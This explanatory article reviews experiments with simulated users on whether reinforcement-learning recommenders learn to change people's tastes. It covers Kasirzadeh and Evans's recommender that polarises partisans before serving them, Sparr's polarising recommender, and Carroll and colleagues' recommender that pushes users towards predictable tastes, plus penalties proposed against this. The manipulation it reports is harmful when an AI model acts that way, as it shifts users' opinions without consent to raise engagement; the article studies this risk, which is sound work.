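# Do recommenders learn to make users easier to please? What experiments with simulated users show

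## The worry, and why it is studied with artificial users

A recommender is software that chooses which items a person sees next, such as the videos on a YouTube home page, the posts in a social media feed or the songs in an automatic playlist. Companies usually judge a recommender by engagement, which means recorded responses such as clicks, likes or minutes watched, and they train it to increase engagement. Engagement can rise because the recommender gets better at finding what people already like. It can also rise because people come to want things that the recommender can supply more easily.

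The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to maximise clicks will learn to make users more predictable by changing their preferences, rather than just showing them what they already like. The system can then keep showing them items they will almost certainly click. Russell also thought that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

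If some tastes yield more clicks than others, and recommendations can move people from one taste to another, then a system that maximises clicks over a long enough period does better by moving them. That logic is hard to fault, but it leaves open whether any working recommender has done this. Changing what a person wants is slow and uncertain, and the extra clicks might be hard to distinguish from random variation, or trivial compared with those gained by matching items more closely to the person's existing tastes. It is also easy to mistake the effect of new information for a change in taste. Someone who discovers a channel and then watches everything on it may like exactly what they liked before.

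Much of the experimental work on this question uses simulated users. Researchers program users whose tastes respond to what they are shown, train a recommender through interactions with many of them, and then check whether and how those tastes have changed. The main experiments of this kind appeared between 2020 and 2023.

### How a recommender comes to plan ahead

Researchers call the set of items a user sees at one step a slate. The recommender's policy is the rule it uses to pick the next slate, based on what it has observed so far. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes the usual way to turn this into a learning problem, which is to model it as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of making one decision after another. The state is what the system has recorded about the user, such as the number of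 clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is the slate. The reward is a number computed from the user's response, such as one point per click. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error in this setting. The learner tries actions, collects rewards, and adjusts the policy towards whatever brought more reward in total. That total is normally a discounted sum,

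R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the current step, R₂ the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that fixes how much the future counts. With γ = 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts for about a third of a click today. With γ = 0 only the current step counts, and researchers call the recommender myopic.

*RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes traditional recommenders as myopic, meaning that they picked the items with the highest predicted immediate engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, typically with reinforcement learning. Changing a user's tastes can raise engagement only later, so a myopic learner has no incentive to do it, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional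 Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out. The paper adds that such a learner need not have an incentive to leave people as they are, so a myopic recommender may still shift tastes by accident.

### What "easy to satisfy" means

Russell wrote about predictability. Carroll and colleagues use the broader idea that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, and their paper gives several reasons why this might be so.

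The reason closest to Russell's is that some people choose less randomly. Suppose two users both prefer cooking videos to football, but one picks the cooking video 70% of the time and the other 95%. Both rank the videos in the same order, but the recommender can rely more on the second user to pick the one that will hold their attention. Users also differ in how strongly they like things. A devoted fan watches to the end where a mildly interested viewer stops halfway, so the fan watches for more minutes even if both choose equally reliably. The last difference is supply, which depends more on the catalogue than on the person. Someone who loves a genre with only forty films will soon run out of them, unlike someone whose favourite genre has thousands.

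Krueger and colleagues begin with a system scored on the accuracy of its predictions. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. A recommender rewarded for clicks doesn't benefit from predictability alone, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a learning system causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The term also covers changes in who the users are, even if nobody's views change. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may drive moderate readers away and keep the extreme ones, which raises its measured performance.

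### A two-topic example

A small invented example shows how the incentive arises. A user clicks on items about topic A with a fixed probability of 0.5. For topic B, the probability starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 each time the recommender shows B, up to a maximum of 0.8. The recommender shows one item per step and earns one point per click. The table compares a policy that always shows A with one that always shows B.

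| Step | Click probability for B | Expected clicks so far, always B | Expected clicks so far, always A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Both policies have 3.5 expected clicks by step 7, and B is ahead from step 8 onwards. By step 20, B has 13.9 expected clicks and the other policy has 10. A recommender that maximises total clicks over any session longer than seven steps should therefore begin with the topic the user likes less.

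The same calculation works with a discount factor γ in place of a fixed session length. Over endless steps, always showing A is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Always showing B starts at 0.2 and gains 0.1 at each of the next six steps, and each gain is permanent, so it is worth (0.2 + 0.1(γ + γ² + … + γ⁶))/(1 − γ). B is worth more when γ + γ² + … + γ⁶ exceeds 3, which is true when γ is above about 0.805.

A myopic recommender that knows the click probabilities never starts. It compares 0.5 with 0.2, shows A, and faces the same comparison at the next step, for ever. (A learner that has to find the probabilities out by experiment is in a slightly different position. If it happened to show B four times while exploring, B would stand at 0.6, and even a myopic recommender with up-to-date estimates would stay with B from then on.)

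By the end, this user is easier to satisfy in two of the senses above. They click on B, their new favourite, four times in five, whereas they clicked on A only half the time. They are also more predictable, because a guess that they will click is now right more often. The total number of clicks would be the same whether B were chess or conspiracy theories, which is why Carroll and colleagues object that standard engagement measures assign no value, positive or negative, to a change in preferences.

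### The parts of a simulated user

The user in the example has the two parts these experiments need. A choice model turns current preferences and a slate into a response; here it is a click probability for each topic. The preference dynamics determine how preferences change after each step; here they add 0.1 to B. A researcher can write both rules by hand, fit them to data, or use a language model in their place.

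Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, a description of Google's toolkit for building such simulations, give a slightly richer user. The user's interests are a point S in some space, and every item is a point F in the same space. The user must take one item from the slate, and the probability of taking any particular item is proportional to exp(−‖F − S‖), so items close to the user's interests are the likeliest choices. After the user consumes an item, the interests move:

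S(new) = S + λq(F − S) + noise

The number q, between −1 and 1, is the item's quality, which the user discovers only by consuming it. The parameter λ sets how impressionable the user is. A good item moves the user's interests towards itself, and a bad one moves them away.

In a one-dimensional example, a user at 0 sees a slate with one item at 0 and one at 1. The user picks the distant item with probability 0.27. If they pick it and find it excellent (q = 1), then with λ = 0.1 and no noise their interests move to 0.1, and their chance of picking the distant item from the same slate rises to 0.31. Enough good items at 1 would move the user most of the way to 1.

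Training then runs as a loop. In the first version of Google's platform, which Ie and colleagues describe, it goes roughly like this:

1. The simulator draws a user with some starting tastes, and a stock of candidate items.
2. It passes the recommender the items and the observable facts about the user, which may leave out the tastes themselves.
3. The recommender's policy returns a slate.
4. The choice model produces a response from the slate and the user's full state, hidden parts included.
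5. The preference dynamics update the user's tastes, while the recommender collects its reward and adjusts its policy.
6. The simulator repeats the exchange until the session ends, and then draws a new user.

### Why researchers do not simply watch people

The simplest reason to use simulated users is that nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the difficulty with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to read an article on federal politics. If Bob's clicks later changed, an analyst who had only the click record couldn't tell whether his tastes had changed or his friends had stopped appearing in the photos. In a simulation,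 the researcher can look up users' tastes at every step, even though the recommender has to guess them from clicks.

Training on real people is also risky, because finding out whether a recommender learns to manipulate its users would require letting it try on them for long enough to succeed. Carroll and colleagues cite the high cost of gathering data with unsafe policies and the danger of side effects. The relevant changes may also be slow. Ie and colleagues point to evidence that the quality and number of advertisements change how people respond to them over months.

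Companies hold enormous logs of past behaviour, but these record what people did under the recommender running at the time, and the question is what they would do under a different one. Mladenov and Hsu (2019), in *RecSim*, a short announcement of the platform, give the example of MovieLens 1M, a widely used set of film ratings. It does not easily support predictions about the long-run performance of a very different policy, because many of the things that influenced users' choices are missing from the data. Old logs from myopic recommenders are especially unhelpful, since a policy that aims at long-term engagement would choose slates that the myopic one seldom showed. A simulation can put the same users, with the same starting tastes, through several recommenders in turn and compare the results, which is impossible with real people because their tastes cannot be reset.

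The drawback of simulated users is that the researcher decides how they respond. Ie and colleagues say that they were not trying to build a perfect simulator and did not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in it. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built their simulated environment so that users would shift, and Carroll and colleagues chose their setup so that an RL recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate.

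### Two questions for the evidence

A recommender may have an incentive to use a strategy without learning to do so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, acquire the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner engages in the behaviour. In the two-topic example, the incentive is present in any session longer than seven steps, but a myopic recommender does not act on it. A recommender that plans ahead may still fail to learn the strategy, because the first three showings of B each bring less reward than A would have, and a learner that stops there never reaches the gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing whether a trained policy exploits its influence on users by comparing it with the policy that the same training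 would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If B stayed at 0.2, a well-trained recommender would show A throughout, so a trained policy that persists with B has learned to use its influence.

The other question is whether the assumed user resembles a person. The 0.1 in the example is made up. If people grew tired of B instead of warming to it, the same recommender with the same discount factor would keep recommending A and would not change their tastes. Finding out which assumption is closer to the truth takes evidence about people, which rerunning the simulation cannot provide.

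## A recommender that polarises simulated voters before serving them

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to choose political posts for simulated users, and it learned to make partisans more partisan before showing them posts they agreed with. They call this user tampering, which means influencing a user's opinions to earn more reward. In the study, first posted in 2021 and published in 2023, they combine a causal argument about what a recommender trained by RL on engagement could gain from changing its users with a small simulation that tests whether a recommender learns to do it.

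### The path from a recommendation to later clicks

The argument uses causal influence diagrams, a notation that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used in *Agent Incentives* to work out which parts of the world a system could gain by influencing. Each node stands for a variable. Squares are the system's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the variable at its start may affect the one at its end. Everitt and colleagues proved that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to a reward. One of their examples was a recommender whose posts change a user's opinions, which then change the user's clicks.

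Kasirzadeh and Evans apply this to a long series of recommendations. They start from the standard description, with its states, actions and rewards, and add the user's opinions and interests, which the recommender never observes. Their reason for adding them is the case of Alice and Bob, the two students whose identical click records hide different interests. If θ stands for the hidden opinions, A for the recommendation, S for the recorded clicks and R for the reward, one chain in the diagram is

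A(x) → θ(x+1) → S(x+2) → R(x+1)

The recommendation at step x affects what the user thinks at the next step, the user's opinions affect the clicks that follow, and the clicks produce the reward. (The reward carries a lower number than the state before it because Kasirzadeh and Evans compute each reward by comparing two successive states.)

A designer cannot simply delete the arrow from opinions to recorded clicks. An RL recommender needs a record of how the user responded to its recent recommendations to learn which ones increase reward later, and any such record depends on the user's opinions.

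The same process could happen outside politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a drinks company whose advertisements show people with its product after a basketball game. A recommender might show a user basketball posts until the user became interested in the sport, and only then show the advertisement.

### When a path becomes an incentive

The path through users' opinions in the diagram does not prove that the recommender gains by changing those opinions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out that a system has a given goal but cannot establish that it does, because an arrow marks only a possible dependence. If left-wing, centrist and right-wing users all clicked equally often on posts that suited them, the path would still be there, but the recommender would have no reason to change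 anyone's opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the recommender can affect the user's opinions and some change in those opinions would raise its expected reward. They say a recommender "exploits" tampering if its trained policy differs, in at least one state, from the one it would have learned on users whose opinions do not respond to recommendations. Exploitation therefore also depends on how well the recommender learns, which cannot be determined from a diagram.

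### Tampering with the environment

In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that if social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, and if their intended task is to serve useful content, then they already tamper with the process that produces their rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. In a recommender, the reward function is a fixed formula, such as one point per click. The recommender's choices alter the chance that a user clicks, but not the formula. That chance belongs to the transition function, so they call the behaviour "transition tampering". Tampering with the reward function would be more like an agent rewriting its own software so that every outcome scored the maximum.

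The disagreement is partly about what clicks are for. If they are supposed to measure usefulness, a recommender that changes people to get more clicks has made them a less accurate measure, and it seems natural to say that it tampered with its reward. But if the company simply wants clicks, the recommender has changed only the user, and the click count still measures what the company wants.

The choice of label matters in practice because researchers have proposed several remedies for reward-function tampering. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, the remedies they examined require a condition called privacy, which means that the variable to be protected has no direct arrow to the next state. Users' opinions do have such an arrow, for the reason given above, so Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that these remedies do not apply here.

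They also draw a much stronger conclusion, that a media recommender built solely with RL is either unsafe or almost certainly not commercially viable. They argue that only a reward that ignored observable engagement would close the path, and that no commercial platform would accept one. But *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, had already described a compromise. The designer trains a separate model to predict whether the user, as they were at the start, would click on a given post, and rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The recommender is then rewarded for finding posts that suit the original user, but not for changing the user's mind. The prediction must leave out any effect of earlier posts, which a designer might achieve by training the model on posts offered one at a time.

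*Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that designers commonly build such models from past clicks, so if people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's choices. The paper argues that one can then still describe the recommender as influencing users in a goal-directed way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tried another remedy in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The method removed the incentive to manipulate preferences, but the experiment showed that removing an incentive does not guarantee safety in an unstable environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans overstate the dilemma, because a reward can use engagement data without rewarding the recommender for changing opinions. Their doubt about whether anyone can make such a recommender safe is easier to defend.

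### Five simulated voters

In the simulation, the recommender shows a user 30 posts, one after another. It takes each post from one of three sources, which are consistently left-wing, centrist and right-wing. A user is nothing more than three numbers, the probabilities of clicking on a post from each source. Kasirzadeh and Evans created five:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
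|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Opinions change by a single rule. When the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a polarisation factor. The same rule applies, with the sides swapped, to right-wing users shown left-wing posts. The formal definition requires only that this factor average more than 1. According to the 2021 version of the paper, the program draws the factor at random between 1.01 and 1.10 each time, for an average of 1.055, and caps click probabilities at 0.75.

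Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they call their version a significant simplification. The simplification makes it easier for the recommender to polarise users. The strong left user ignores nine in ten right-wing posts, but every one of them affects the user's opinions, even without a click. Centrist posts and posts from the user's own side have no effect on opinions, so nothing makes a partisan more moderate. Users also can't get annoyed and leave.

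The recommender is given only the number of posts it has shown so far from each source and the number of those the user clicked on, not the three probabilities. It earns one point per click, and its discount factor is γ = 0.999, so a click 29 steps from now is worth 97% of a click now. The program picks one of the five users at random for each training session.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest RL methods. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action in that state. After each step it adjusts the entry:

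Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the learner shows a right-wing post to a left-wing user and gets no click. The reward is 0, but if the table already has high values for states in which left-wing users have seen many right-wing posts, the entry for showing that post still goes up. Over many sessions, later clicks raise the entries for the earlier posts that made them more likely.

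### Profile, polarise, satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained recommender for 10,000 sessions with each user and plotted how often it chose each source at each step. With the two left-wing users, the recommender shows centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, and the user's response indicates which kind of user it is serving. In the second quarter it shows mostly right-wing posts, although these users click on only one in ten of them. For the rest of the session it shows mostly left-wing posts, which the user is now more likely to click on. The pattern for right-wing users is the same, with left and right swapped.

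The second phase is the evidence of tampering. If opinions were fixed, a recommender that had identified a left-wing user would lose an expected 0.3 or 0.2 clicks each time it showed a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one, with no later gain. A well-trained policy would not do this for a quarter of a session.

The centrist user works as a control. Neither wing is this user's favourite, so the polarisation rule never applies and no post changes the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that the recommender used no polarising strategy on this user and showed posts in proportion to the user's initial preferences. This is evidence against the possibility that the recommender had simply learned to alternate between sources.

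They also tried the policy on four users who were not in the training set, again for 10,000 sessions each. Two were more extreme than any of the original five. The other two were partisans who disliked the centre more than the opposing side, such as a right-wing user with probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.35. The same three phases appeared. The new users differed from the old ones only in their starting probabilities and followed the same polarisation rule, so the test shows that the policy works with unfamiliar tastes, but not whether it would work with users who respond differently to opposing posts.

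### What the polarising was worth

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the policy with a crude baseline that picks sources at random for the first third of the session, then always shows the source with the best click rate so far. The baseline earned similar total reward. They think this makes the result more worrying, because the learner came to polarise users even though a policy not aimed at polarising them would have earned about as much. Each time they retrained the learner, it developed the same strategy with small variations.

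The baseline polarises partisans too, because about a third of its ten random posts come from the side the user opposes. Kasirzadeh and Evans partly acknowledge this when they mention a handful of polarising recommendations made by chance. To show how much this matters, the table gives the strong left user's expected clicks under five fixed plans, estimated from the simulation's rules with the average polarisation factor of 1.055.

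| Plan for 30 posts | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| 30 left-wing | 12.0 |
| 10 right-wing, then 20 left-wing | 14.7 |
| 4 centrist and 4 left-wing, then 22 left-wing | 10.8 |
| 4 centrist and 4 left-wing, then 7 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.4 |
| 10 at random, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 |

The first two plans are for a recommender that somehow knows the user's politics from the start. Ten right-wing posts raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.68, and the whole session yields over a fifth more clicks than honest service. The real recommender has to spend time finding out whom it is dealing with. The third plan does that and then serves the user honestly, while the fourth roughly follows the three phases that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe. Polarising now adds only about 0.6 of a click. (The trained policy can adapt to each click, so it may do somewhat better than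 any fixed plan.)

The last row approximates the baseline but slightly overstates its clicks, because after ten random posts the baseline will sometimes pick the wrong source. If opinions could not change, the same plan would earn 10.0 clicks, so about 1.7 of its 11.7 clicks come from opinion changes it caused by accident when it showed right-wing posts. The comparison therefore suggests that in this simulation accidental polarising earns about as many clicks as deliberate polarising, and that the gain available to the learner was modest and would shrink further with a weaker polarisation factor. It does not establish that a recommender could have earned as many clicks without changing its users' opinions.

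### Would a practical learner find the strategy?

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose tabular Q-learning because it has been proved to converge to the best policy, even if that policy is only slightly better than the others. Real platforms could not use it, because the table for a real catalogue would be impossibly large. Even this toy problem has nearly two million possible states. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the values, but it has no such guarantee. Kasirzadeh and Evans worried that a deep learner might settle on a good, harmless policy even when a better one involved tampering. They would then have learned little about whether the incentive to tamper existed.

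The theorem's guarantee applies when the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. The Alice and Bob example shows that click counts do not, since two users with the same counts may have different politics. This makes the guarantee less secure here. Repeated training runs gave the same policy, which is better evidence than the theorem.

Kasirzadeh and Evans left deep RL to later work, and nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of their experiment with it. Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with PPO, a deep RL method, but their simulated users were built quite differently. One small study, Pantea's bachelor's thesis *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), suggests that deep RL recommenders can fail to plan ahead. It tested two forms of deep Q-learning on simulated users whose interests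 shifted with what they consumed. With a moderate discount factor, neither learned to give up immediate engagement for more of it later. A discount factor of 0.999 would reward planning more, so this is only weak evidence about what would happen in the polarisation experiment.

The closest successor is a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), which set out to show that someone could deliberately build a recommender to change political beliefs. Sparr used a form of deep Q-learning and a more elaborate simulated user, whose political belief is a number between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Posts come in seven categories, from far left to far right. A post less than one unit away from the user's belief pulls the belief towards it, and a more distant post pushes it away. Posts have more influence on users who have clicked more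 often, and users who see too many posts they don't want may leave for good.

Sparr trained three recommenders. One earned a point for any click, the polarising one only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, and the depolarising one only for clicks on centrist and mildly partisan posts. None earned points directly for changing users' beliefs. But moderate users seldom click on extreme posts, so the polarising recommender could earn much more if it first made them extreme.

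The recommender polarised its 1,000 test users, whose beliefs ended up bunched near −0.8 and 0.8. It first showed mildly partisan users mildly partisan posts, which raised their engagement, and then moved on to extreme ones. Centrists' beliefs were harder to change, and close to half of them quit. The recommender that earned points for any click changed beliefs far less. Its users ended up around −0.5 and 0.25, near the two peaks of the original population, and on average it showed no far-left or far-right posts.

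| Recommender | Share of posts clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Points for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising | 51% | 23% |
| Hand-written rule | 61% | 20% |

Sparr's experiment shows that a deep learner can move simulated users a long way when its designer rewards it for clicks that only changed users will give. It does not show that rewarding engagement in general would have the same effect, and the recommender rewarded for any click is some evidence that it need not. This is probably because these users' chance of clicking depends on how far a post is from their own belief, so an extremist shown extreme posts clicks no more often than a moderate shown moderate ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, partisans click more as they become more polarised, so a recommender can get more clicks by polarising them. However, the recommender rewarded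 for any click did slightly worse on clicks than the hand-written rule, which tries out different posts at first and then repeats whichever category has done best. It may not have found the best policy available, so its behaviour is weak evidence that the best policy would have left users' beliefs alone.

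## Users who adopt convenient tastes, and a recommender that exploits it

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarised users were worth more to the recommender because they clicked more often. Carroll and colleagues built users who differ in how predictably they choose, which is closer to the worry that Russell, a co-author, had raised in *Human Compatible*. These users form an idea of what the feed will offer and adopt tastes that it can satisfy, rather than reacting against posts from the other side. A recommender trained with RL learned to exploit this, and moved its users to the tastes that made them most predictable.

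### Preferences as directions on a circle

Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. A user's engagement with an item is the inner product xᵀu of the item x and the preference u. Both have length 1, so this is the cosine of the angle between them. Engagement is 1 when the item and the preference point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The program divides the circle into 36 directions, 10° apart. The directions have no meaning of their own, so 90° could stand for jazz or for chess.

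A slate in this simulation is a mixture that contains each of the 36 kinds of item in some proportion. The user takes one item from it, with probability

P(x) ∝ P(x in slate) · exp(β xᵀu)

The first factor makes users more likely to choose common items, and the second makes them more likely to choose items close to their taste. The parameter β sets how strongly taste affects their choice. If a slate holds equal amounts of two kinds of item, one that matches the user's preference exactly and one that is 60° away, the user chooses the matching kind 62% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 4.

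This simulated world leaves out other reasons why some tastes might be easier to satisfy. The catalogue contains the same amount of every kind of item, so items for one taste are no scarcer than items for another, and no user likes their favourite items more than another user likes theirs. Users also have to take something from every slate, so they cannot ignore the recommender or leave.

### Where the incentive lies

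Some tastes are more profitable than others because β varies around the circle, with a low peak of 1 at 80° and a high peak of 4 at 270°. Carroll and colleagues put the peaks there to create an incentive to make users more predictable. Users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, so a typical user begins 50° from the low peak and 140° from the high one.

The difference between the peaks would affect engagement even on a feed with no personalisation. Suppose a slate contains every kind of item equally, and β stays fixed. The user's average engagement is then the average of cos θ, where θ is the angle between item and preference, with each angle weighted by exp(β cos θ). This equals I₁(β)/I₀(β), a ratio of modified Bessel functions, which is about 0.45 for β = 1 and 0.86 for β = 4. A user at 270° would therefore engage almost twice as much, on average, as a user at 80°.

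Personalisation narrows the engagement gap between more and less predictable users, because a recommender that knows a user's taste can remove most of the items they might pick by mistake. The recommenders in the experiment used slates that cluster around one direction, with a standard deviation of 60°. If such a slate is centred exactly on the user's preference, average engagement rises to about 0.74 for β = 1 and 0.89 for β = 4. The predictable user's advantage shrinks from 0.42 per step to 0.15, which is still a worthwhile gain for the recommender if the user stays long enough.

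### How users choose what to want next

The rule for changing tastes comes from economics. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) propose that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. Someone who moves from a city to a village might keep judging life there by city standards, or might come to care about what villages do well. Changing their standards would make them happier, but only by standards they don't yet hold.

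In the simplest version of the theory, a person with worldview α picks the next worldview α′ that maximises

(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′))

Here z(α′) is what the person would do under the new worldview, and U measures how good that is, judged by the new worldview (first term) or the present one (second term). The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the present worldview. Bernheim and colleagues prove that someone who follows this rule and has a finite number of possible actions cannot cycle between worldviews. Each change leaves the person more satisfied with what they do than they were before, so the changes eventually stop.

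Carroll and colleagues replace worldviews with preferences and actions with items. A user with preference u gives each possible next preference u′ the value

V(u′) = E[λ xᵀu + (1 − λ) xᵀu′]

where x is the item they expect to consume at the next step. The user then picks a new preference at random, with high-value ones more likely. (The formula in the paper describes x only as an item from the slate the user expects. If u′ had no effect on x, the first term would be the same for every candidate, and the user's present taste would not matter. The rule makes sense if the user will choose x with the new preference, as in the original theory.)

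The users in the experiment are stubborn. The experiment sets λ to 0.9, so nine tenths of the value of a new taste depends on how much the user would like its consequences by their present taste. A higher λ makes users less flexible, although Carroll and colleagues call it "mindset flexibility" and describe it as openness to changing one's preferences. Bernheim and colleagues, whose λ has the same place in the formula, describe a person with the highest possible λ as maximally inflexible.

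The recommender influences users' preferences through their expectations about future slates. A user expects the most common kinds of item in the current slate to become even more common. The expected share of each kind is proportional to the cube of its current share, so a user who sees 60% football and 40% cooking expects 77% football and 23% cooking next time. Carroll and colleagues justify this by availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. The slates affect the user's later preferences, but the user's own choices do not.

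The table applies the rule to a user at 130° who is considering a jump to one of the two peaks. In the first two columns of values, the user expects an even mix of content. In the last, the recommender has just shown a slate centred on 270°, with a standard deviation of 60°.

| Candidate preference | Even mix, λ = 0.9 | Even mix, λ = 0.1 | Slate centred on 270°, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.30 | 0.43 | −0.64 |
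| 270° | −0.51 | 0.71 | −0.55 |

With an even mix and λ = 0.9, the user much prefers 80°. Someone with a taste at 270° would be very satisfied, but by choosing items this user currently dislikes. With λ = 0.1, the user would prefer 270° without any encouragement from the recommender. The last column shows that when the slate is full of items near 270°, a taste for items near 80° becomes less convenient than a taste at 270°. Both values are now negative, and a real run gives the user 34 other directions to choose from, so they may well shift partway toward 270° first.

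### What the recommenders learned

Carroll and colleagues trained their recommenders with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a neural network gives each possible action a probability, and training gradually raises the probabilities of actions that led to more reward than expected. The network had a memory, so its choices could depend on earlier steps. It chose among six slates, each concentrated on a different part of the circle. The RL recommender used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The myopic recommender used the same network and training procedure with γ = 0, so any difference between the two should come from planning ahead.

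Both had far more help than Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner, which saw only counts of posts and clicks. In the main experiment, they trained directly on the simulated users, and the program used the true rules of user behaviour to infer what each user probably wanted. At every step it gave the recommender its best estimates of the user's starting preference, their present one, and the one they would have had with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues did this to speed up training, and note that it does not change which policy is best. It does make the best policy easier to find. The experiment is therefore a good test of what the incentive leads to when learning is easy, and a poor test of whether a recommender on a real platform would discover the same strategy. (They also trained recommenders on a user model learned from simulated logs.)

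The RL recommender drove users away from 130° and concentrated them around the high peak at 270°. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect. When users saw an even mix of content at every step, their preferences instead drifted towards 80° and stayed fairly spread out.

Over 1,000 simulated sessions of ten steps each, the RL policy earned an average total engagement of 7.49, against 5.71 for the myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same items by the users' initial preferences. The RL policy's total fell to −0.08 and the myopic policy's to 1.99. Items picked with no regard to users' tastes would score 0 on average, so by this measure the RL policy did no better than that.

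It is harder to say how much of the extra engagement came from moving users to 270°. By the rough figures above, well-aimed slates would produce engagement of at most about 7.4 over ten steps from users who stayed at 80°, and about 8.9 from those who stayed at 270°. The RL policy's 7.49 is close to the lower figure, probably because it spent the early steps of each session moving users. A policy that settled users near 80° would not have had to move them as far, but the published results do not show how much engagement it would have produced. The myopic policy's results do not show this either, since it also pushed users towards 270°, though less. Longer sessions would favour 270° more clearly.

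Carroll and colleagues designed this setting so that an RL recommender would act on such an incentive, and they say that not every real setting would lead it to do so. They drew on economics for their simulated users' rules, but cannot guarantee that the results would apply to real people, whose tastes depend on beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about what the feed will contain. The experiment also covers only one group of users, all of whom start far from the profitable taste. If they had started near 270°, the same recommender would have had no incentive to shift their tastes.

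### A penalty for changing users

Carroll and colleagues wanted a score that would fall when a policy changed users in ways nobody had approved. Since they had no definition of a bad change, they started from changes that seemed fairly safe and measured how far the changes a policy caused departed from those.

Carroll and colleagues used two baselines. The simpler one is the user's initial preference, so any change from it counts as suspect. They call this baseline very crude, because people change their minds all the time and a recommender that tried to stop them would also be undesirable.

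The other is what Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shift, the change that would occur if the user saw random slates. Their ideal was a user who could see and consider all content directly, with no recommender choosing what to show. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they treat a random recommender, which has no strategy, as an approximation to having no recommender. In the simulation, a random slate is an even mix of all 36 kinds of item at every step, which is why natural shift moves these users towards 80°.

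For either baseline, the penalty depends on the items users chose. At each step, the program compares the engagement an item brings under the user's actual preference with the engagement it would bring under the baseline preference:

D = Σ E[xᵀu(actual) − xᵀu(baseline)]

If the recommender has given someone a taste for things that their baseline self would dislike, D is large. The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus a multiple ν of D for each baseline. Because the actual engagement appears in every D, the terms can be collected into

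(1 − 2ν)·xᵀu(actual) + ν·xᵀu(initial) + ν·xᵀu(natural)

Carroll and colleagues weighted the three parts equally (ν = 1/3). In effect, three versions of the user grade every item: the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with a random feed.

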